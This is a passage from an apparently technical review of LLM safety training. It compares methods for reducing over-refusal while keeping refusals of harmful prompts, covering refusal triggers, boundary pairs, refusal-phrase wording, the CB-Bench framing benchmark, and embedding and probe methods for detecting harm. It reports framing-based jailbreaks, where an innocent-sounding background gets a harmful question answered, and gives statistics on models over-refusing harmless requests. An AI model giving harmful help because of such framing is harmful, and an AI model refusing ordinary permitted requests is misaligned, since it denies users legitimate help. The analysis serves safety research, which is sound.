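The triggers reduced over-refusal in every case, but they raised attack success more than DCR did. Attack success on SORRY-Bench was 4 to 7 percentage points higher than with Alpaca under supervised fine-tuning, and 17 points higher under reinforcement learning. The paper's scoring may overstate these increases because it counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the response is harmless.

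The improvements in over-refusal may also be overstated. The Llama 3 model trained with Alpaca refused 96% of school mathematics problems, far more than after normal refusal training. The models in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* were also trained on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, but refused between 28% and 66% of OR-Bench prompts. Even with triggers, the models refused more than half of the OR-Bench prompts, much more than before safety training.

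How closely the harmless examples resemble harmful prompts also matters. When Llama 3 trained on rewrites instead of the original triggers, its refusal rate on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6% with level 2 rewrites and 60.3% with level 3. Attack success on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%, respectively. Harmless examples very close to the harmful prompts teach the model where refusal should stop, but also seem to weaken some refusals of harmful prompts.

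### Keeping the topic and changing the act

A refusal trigger keeps most of a harmful prompt's wording. The two prompts in each boundary pair in *Safety for Whom?* instead share a topic but differ in what the user wants the model to do, so the topic alone isn't enough to determine which one to refuse. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency acted maliciously and deserves condemnation.

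"Harmful" here means against a particular deployment's rules. Many general-purpose assistants would write the second text, but a public-sector assistant might have to stay neutral. The experiment therefore tests whether training can make a model refuse the requests a developer wants it to refuse, not whether the developer's choice is right.

A language model generated the pairs from harmful training prompts. Qwen3-8B was then trained on the harmful prompts with refusals, either alone or together with 4,986 harmless counterparts. Qwen3-8B first wrote its own answers to the counterparts, and training penalised it for moving away from its original predictions on them. The test used 1,539 new pairs generated from an earlier set of political prompts.

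Adding the counterparts reduced the refusal rate from 32.94% to 4.16% on the harmless test prompts and from 91.88% to 87.72% on the harmful ones. The model wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless prompts and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones. Whether that is an improvement overall depends on how much damage each kind of error does.

Repeating some runs with a second random seed changed the refusal rate by up to 3.1 percentage points on the harmful prompts and 6.5 on the harmless ones. The fall in over-refusal is therefore much too large to be chance. The 4-point loss on harmful prompts is less certain, but there were losses of a similar size in two further comparisons, which each added harmless counterparts to a mixture that already included general harmless data.

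| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.0% → 4.6% | 90.6% → 87.8% | 13.2% → 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82.0% → 28.7% | 85.3% → 81.0% | 18.0% → 19.2% |

The last column shows that learning to tell political explanation from political advocacy did not help with questions about killing processes or buying coke. The rate of unsafe responses on three general sets of harmful prompts also hardly changed, going from 18.5% to 18.2% in Qwen3-8B and from 45.5% to 44.0% in the DeepSeek model. The harm to refusal behaviour therefore seems limited to the same topic as the benefit.

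The model needs other examples to handle other kinds of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Safety for Whom?* also generated 11,955 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, using 18 categories, several of which match XSTest's types. Adding these prompts sharply reduced over-refusal on XSTest, which is unsurprising given the overlap. The effect on unsafe responses is unclear, because they fell according to the main text but rose according to the caption for the same results.

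The source of the helpful answers also matters. In one comparison, training Qwen3-8B on its own answers to general harmless prompts, rather than another model's, reduced refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2% but modestly increased unsafe responses to harmful prompts. Wu and colleagues also used a model's own answers for harmless requests placed inside jailbreak wrappers. These examples teach a similar distinction between a request and its framing.

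### Explaining the harm without a stock refusal

Over-refusal can also come from the wording of the target response. Most training refusals start with a phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then give reasons. *Refuse without Refusal* separates these parts by training base models on the same 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests each time, but with different parts of the response.

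Without the opening phrase, the target response to a request about counterfeiting might say only that making fake money is illegal and has serious consequences. This is still a refusal. A second version makes the reasons generic by replacing "counterfeiting money" with "this kind of behaviour", and a third explicitly names the requested act and its risk.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage for Llama-3.1-8B, then for Mistral 7B. OKTest is another set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The last two columns show how often the models complied with harmful requests.

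| Target response | XSTest answered | OKTest answered | AdvBench complied | MaliciousInstruct complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase and reasons | 39 / 49 | 41 / 55 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| Refusal phrase only | 48 / 56 | 44 / 53 | 3 / 5 | 2 / 1 |
| Reasons only | 71 / 75 | 60 / 77 | 2 / 4 | 6 / 6 |
| Generic reasons only | 66 / 69 | 60 / 79 | 3 / 4 | 2 / 3 |
| Request-specific reasons only | 80 / 83 | 72 / 85 | 4 / 6 | 5 / 8 |

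When the refusal phrase was removed, the share of XSTest prompts answered rose 32 percentage points in Llama and 26 in Mistral, while compliance with harmful requests rose by at most 6 points. Request-specific reasons reduced over-refusal most, but in Mistral they also raised compliance on MaliciousInstruct from 0% to 8%. Generic reasons achieved most of the reduction in over-refusal with a smaller rise in harmful compliance.

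Jailbreaks did not become more successful on average. Across four sets of adversarial or otherwise harmful prompts, Llama's average compliance rate was 20% with reasons alone and 21% with reasons plus the refusal phrase. For Mistral, the rates were 15% and 16%. The published jailbreak comparison doesn't include request-specific reasons, the version whose results worsened most on plain requests.

The regularity of the opening phrase seems to matter more than its meaning. When every reasons-only response began with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of the XSTest prompts, almost as few as with a real refusal phrase. Using 15 different refusal phrases instead of one raised the rate from 39% to 55%. This is probably because, with a fixed opening, the model learns the same first few words from every harmful example, so the training steps reinforce one another. A dangerous-sounding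 word can then be enough to produce that opening. This fits the gradient-based account, which also focuses on the first token of the response.

In a further experiment, the model trained on 256 responses that gave only reasons, except that about 51 of them, all to requests containing one chosen word, also began with a refusal phrase. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless questions about shooting that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while its answers to most other questions changed little. For "steal", the rate fell from 64% to 52%. The effect for "money" was less specific to the word. The rate fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the refusal phrase was attached to any of the other four words, and the difference between 36% and 42% is only three questions out of 50.

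## Where wording and embeddings fail to show harm

Any method that chooses neighbouring prompts by embedding distance assumes that prompts with similar meanings are similarly harmful. Two studies test parts of that assumption. In the first, how a user framed the same question often changed whether open models refused it. The second found that similarity to an average safe response barely separates safe responses from unsafe ones, although another calculation on the same embeddings does better. Other researchers report that a simple classifier can detect harmful intent from a chat model's internal states. These findings are compatible because a representation can contain information about harm that has little effect on overall distance.

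### Separating the framing from the question

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, introduced CB-Bench, a test in which each request consists of some background and a question. The background sets the semantic risk, which is how dangerous the request sounds. The question sets the outcome risk, which is how much damage a full answer could do. Crossing the two gives four cells, as in this example about locks:

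| Background | Question with a harmful outcome | Question with a harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds dangerous | Someone planning to enter an absent owner's flat asks how to pick a common lock | Someone who has been picking neighbours' locks asks what the law says about owning lockpicks |
| Sounds innocent | A trainee locksmith asks how to pick a common lock | A criminology student asks what the law says about owning lockpicks |

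The question is the same within each column. GPT-4o wrote the requests, and the researchers kept the best 150 groups of four, covering 15 subjects such as gene editing and anonymous payments.

The benchmark measures two errors. Among groups in which the model refuses the harmful question with the dangerous background, the jailbreak rate is the share in which it answers that question with the innocent background. Among groups in which the model answers the harmless question with the innocent background, the over-refusal rate is the share in which it refuses that question with the dangerous background. (The paper's appendix has "accepts" instead of "refuses" in this second definition, evidently by mistake.) The jailbreak rate excludes groups in which the model answers the harmful question even with the dangerous background, so it measures sensitivity to framing, not how often the model gives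 harmful answers.

| Model | Jailbreak rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.9% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 42.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.2% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.6% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, non-reasoning | 20.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 18.1% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.8% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78.3% | 5.3% |
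| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.6% | 9.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 65.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.8% | 46.2% |

A model that based its refusals only on the background would score 100% on both errors, and one that used only the question would score 0% on both. No model in the table exceeds 50% on both. Llama-3-8B comes closer to refusing whenever either part looks risky, which would give 0% on the first error and 100% on the second. The DeepSeek models come closer to refusing only when both parts look risky, which would give 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Wu, Quan and colleagues call the problem "consequence-blindness", but that term is too strong, because the responses clearly depend on the question as well as the background.

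They also conclude that reasoning models do worse, mainly because they over-refuse more. This fits the two versions of Qwen3-30B but not the DeepSeek models. DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B over-refused much less than Meta's chat version, but its jailbreak rate was almost four times as high.

Some of the benchmark's labels are debatable. Answering the trainee locksmith counts as a failure, which makes sense only if a stated purpose should never change the response. A model can't check who is asking, but many people would still want it to help with an ordinary lock. In another group, a user claims to have gathered materials for a bomb and asks about the legal penalties. Refusing counts as over-refusal, although simply answering may not be the best response either.

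### Training a model to reason about consequences

To reduce both errors, Wu, Quan and colleagues built CS-Chain-4k, a training set of 4,000 prompts with responses that reason about the possible consequences of answering. It contains 2,400 harmful prompts, 1,800 of them adversarial, and 1,600 harmless prompts that sound harmful. A Qwen3 reasoning model wrote five responses to each candidate prompt. The researchers kept a prompt if at least one response was safe, then chose one of the five at random. As described, this procedure could let unsafe responses into the training data.

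They compared it with two other sets built from the same prompts. One contains general safety reasoning, and the other contains the same responses with the reasoning removed. The last two columns show the share of XSTest prompts the model answered and the share of harmful SORRY-Bench prompts it complied with.

| Model and training | Jailbreak rate | Over-refusal rate | XSTest answered | SORRY-Bench complied |
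|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 60.6% | 26.0% | 65.6% | 41.0% |
| with no reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% | 68.7% | 19.3% |
| with safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 68.4% | 22.1% |
| with consequence reasoning | 16.7% | 53.2% | 70.6% | 18.6% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 70.1% | 17.3% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| with no reasoning | 8.7% | 74.2% | 41.9% | 6.9% |
| with safety reasoning | 24.6% | 52.9% | 62.4% | 22.2% |
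| with consequence reasoning | 20.0% | 51.3% | 67.9% | 15.9% |

Consequence reasoning greatly reduced the jailbreak rate, but over-refusal on CB-Bench doubled in Qwen and tripled in Mistral. The paper claims that consequence reasoning reduces over-refusal, which is true compared with the other two training sets, and for Qwen on XSTest, but not compared with the original models on CB-Bench.

Training with reasoning also reduced the models' combined error, though, rather than only making them more cautious. The two CB-Bench error rates added up to about 87 points in both original models. After training without reasoning, they added up to 84 in Qwen and 83 in Mistral, so a rise in one error offset most of the improvement in the other. Consequence reasoning lowered the sums to 70 and 71. General safety reasoning lowered them to 75 and 78, but each rate comes from at most 150 groups, so the small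 difference between the two kinds could be chance. Reasoning of either kind seems to help, but the evidence that reasoning about consequences helps more is weak.

### Similarity to an average safe response

CB-Bench varies wording but doesn't measure the distance between embeddings. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests a distance-based rule that other researchers proposed for detecting models with hidden harmful behaviour. The rule averages the embeddings of known safe responses to get a "safe prototype", then scores a new response by its similarity to that average.

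Let z be a response's embedding, scaled to length 1, and let μ_s and μ_u be the average embeddings of safe and unsafe responses. The prototype score is the cosine similarity

z · μ_s / ‖μ_s‖

The alternative, difference of means, measures how far the response lies along the line from the unsafe average to the safe one:

z · (μ_s − μ_u)

A made-up example with two numbers per embedding shows why the prototype can fail. Suppose the first number reflects topic and style, the second reflects safety, and the average embeddings are μ_s = (0.80, 0.10) for safe responses and μ_u = (0.85, −0.10) for unsafe ones. The average prototype score is about 0.81 for safe responses and 0.83 for unsafe ones, so unsafe responses look slightly more "similar to safe" because of their topic and style. Subtracting μ_u from μ_s gives (−0.05, 0.20), and scores that use these values as weights depend mostly on the second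 number. Safe responses then correctly score higher, averaging −0.02 compared with about −0.06 for unsafe ones.

The averages always fall in this order because the gap between them, ‖μ_s − μ_u‖², can't be negative, but the scores of individual safe and unsafe responses can still overlap. AUC, also called AUROC, measures this overlap as the probability that a randomly chosen safe response scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means that unsafe responses tend to score higher.

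Kadadekar used three datasets, splitting each so that no prompt appeared in both training and test data:

- **BeaverTails:** 1,868 test responses with human labels, all to prompts that had received both safe and unsafe responses.
- **PKU-SafeRLHF:** 1,743 test pairs with human labels, each containing a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt.
- **Aegis 2.0:** 948 test responses that a jury of language models had labelled, without matched prompts.

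Two of the four encoders, MiniLM and MPNet, are standard models for measuring sentence similarity. The other two average the final internal states of small Qwen chat models. The next table leaves out responses that open with a refusal, because a stock phrase would make safe responses easy to identify. Each cell gives the AUC for the prototype, then for difference of means.

| Encoder | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
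|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.523 / 0.578 | 0.491 / 0.664 | 0.357 / 0.774 |
| MPNet | 0.501 / 0.582 | 0.457 / 0.686 | 0.389 / 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.543 / 0.603 | 0.505 / 0.703 | 0.382 / 0.756 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.534 / 0.608 | 0.488 / 0.724 | 0.407 / 0.763 |

The prototype is close to chance on BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF and clearly below chance on Aegis. Difference of means does better in every case. Leaving out the refusals changed no AUC by more than 0.015, because few responses opened with one.

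With refusals included, a classifier using 12 surface features of the text, such as length and punctuation, had AUCs of 0.561, 0.640 and 0.615 on the three datasets, higher than the prototype with any encoder. Difference of means beat this classifier in every case, so it probably captures more than those surface features.

Difference of means is still a poor filter. When Kadadekar set thresholds meant to let through 5% of unsafe responses, it accepted only 7–10% of the safe responses in BeaverTails and 15–26% in PKU-SafeRLHF. A direction calculated from one dataset also worked less well on the others, with AUCs between 0.53 and 0.70.

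### What the result implies for prompts

The study embeds responses, so it doesn't measure how close harmful prompts are to harmless ones. It also compares each response with an average, while a consistency penalty compares individual prompts. But the algebra applies to any embeddings. The average embedding of refused prompts shows where those prompts lie. Finding the direction that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones also requires harmless prompts for comparison.

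In one confound check, Kadadekar tried to predict whether a response was unsafe from the prompt's embedding alone, by comparing it with the average for each class. On the full datasets, the AUC was 0.68–0.73 for BeaverTails and 0.74–0.83 for PKU-SafeRLHF. Some subjects attract more unsafe responses than others, so a prompt's embedding helps predict risk. A classifier can therefore seem to recognise unsafe responses when it has partly learned which subjects are risky.

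In the matched data, the AUC fell to 0.52–0.55 for BeaverTails and exactly 0.5 for PKU-SafeRLHF. The PKU-SafeRLHF result was inevitable because both responses in a pair share a prompt and so get the same score. Matching removes the subject as a clue, but it doesn't show that prompt embeddings contain no information about harm. Testing that would require boundary pairs, which share a subject but differ in harm.

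### Reading harm from hidden states

The case that models do represent harm rests mostly on linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal state. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, trained such probes on five chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They took the state at the last token of the input, before the model had begun to respond, and calculated

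p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the state, w and b are learned, and p is the predicted probability of harm. The AUROC was above 0.9 in every model family, including on held-out data.

However, their prompts were not matched by topic, so a probe could separate the harmful from the harmless by subject alone. The harmful prompts covered subjects such as violence and malware, while the harmless ones came from sources such as Alpaca's everyday instructions and GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

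The results for individual layers add to this doubt. Goel and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.9 even in early layers, where a model has done little to combine the words into an overall meaning. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between each layer's state and a learned harm direction. For harmful prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, this similarity stays near zero until about layer 8, then rises through the middle layers to at least about 0.4. The two studies use different methods and data, but the high AUROC in the earliest layers may come largely from vocabulary.

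*False Sense of Security* (2025) provides more direct evidence of such shortcuts. One probe was 99–100% accurate on four sets of harmful prompts but only 18–37% accurate on "cleaned" versions, apparently because it still labelled most of them malicious. The paper concludes that such probes rely on instruction format and trigger words. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) also suggests that results depend on the test data. Its probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 99% on WildJailbreak but 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on Aegis 2.0.

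The probe that Wu, Quan and colleagues trained on CB-Bench is a better test, because the four prompts in a group share a narrow subject. They trained it only on the cells where the background and the question match in risk, then tested it on the cells where they don't. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, it identified the outcome risk almost perfectly, even though the model's responses often didn't reflect that risk. But the harmful questions ask how to do something, while most of the harmless ones ask about laws, ethics or consequences, so the probe may have learned to tell these two kinds of question apart.

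Kadadekar's matched responses avoid this problem by holding the prompt constant. A linear classifier trained on both classes reached an AUC of 0.73–0.84 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.63–0.70 on BeaverTails. Harm therefore still seems to be linearly detectable, but much less reliably than an AUROC above 0.9 suggests. These figures again describe responses, and an equally strict test on prompts could give higher or lower ones.

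### How harm can be readable but have little effect on distance

A linear probe can ignore everything except one direction, while distance combines differences in all of them. To see how much this matters, write a prompt's state, scaled to length 1, as

h = a·v + √(1 − a²)·u

where v is the harm direction, a is the cosine similarity between the state and that direction, and u contains everything else, such as topic and style. The cosine similarity between two prompts is then

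a·a′ + √(1 − a²) · √(1 − a′²) · (u · u′)

Take a harmful prompt with a = 0.4, about the level that *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports for late layers, and two possible neighbours:

- **A harmless look-alike:** a′ = 0 and the same topic and style, so u · u′ = 1. The similarity is √0.84 ≈ 0.92.
- **A harmful prompt on another subject:** a′ = 0.4 and u · u′ = 0.3. The similarity is 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.3 ≈ 0.41.

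The harmless look-alike is much closer, although a probe that read only *a* would separate it from both harmful prompts without error. Kadadekar's safe and unsafe averages are consistent with this. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.825 to 0.999, so the two classes shared most of what their embeddings contained.

The example shows only that the two findings can both be true; real prompts may be arranged differently. The value of 0.3 is invented, and a learned harm direction may also encode some information about topic and style.

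### Choosing neighbours for consistency training

If the weight w(x, x′) in the general objective is cosine similarity, the harmless look-alike in this example counts more than twice as much as the other harmful prompt. A method that used only the nearest neighbour would therefore train the model to refuse the look-alike. Distance is more useful for finding look-alikes that need a label than for deciding what the label should be.

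One remedy is to compare harm scores as well, for instance by giving a pair zero weight when its two values of a differ by more than 0.2. This removes the look-alike and keeps the other harmful prompt. But the filter would also discard some of the pairs that matter most. If a model fails to recognise a disguised request as harmful, that request also gets a low score, so the filter drops its pairing with the plain request whose refusal it should share. The filter would keep requests that the model recognises as harmful but still answers, like many of those in Aziz and colleagues' low-resource languages. It should also keep most ordinary paraphrases, since *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes its pattern as stable under rewording.

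It also matters which token's hidden state is used to compare prompts. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), states at the last token of the user's instruction group by harmfulness, while states at the template tokens that follow it group by whether the model refuses. Neighbours chosen using the template tokens would therefore tend to be prompts the model already treats alike. A harmful request that the model wrongly answers could then be grouped with harmless ones, and a consistency penalty would reinforce the mistake.

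A harm direction also needs testing on boundary pairs before using it to choose neighbours, because a probe that has learned trigger words rather than harm would pair "kill a process" with "kill a person". If the direction passes, it may be accurate enough to label the prompts directly, which would reduce the need for the consistency penalty.
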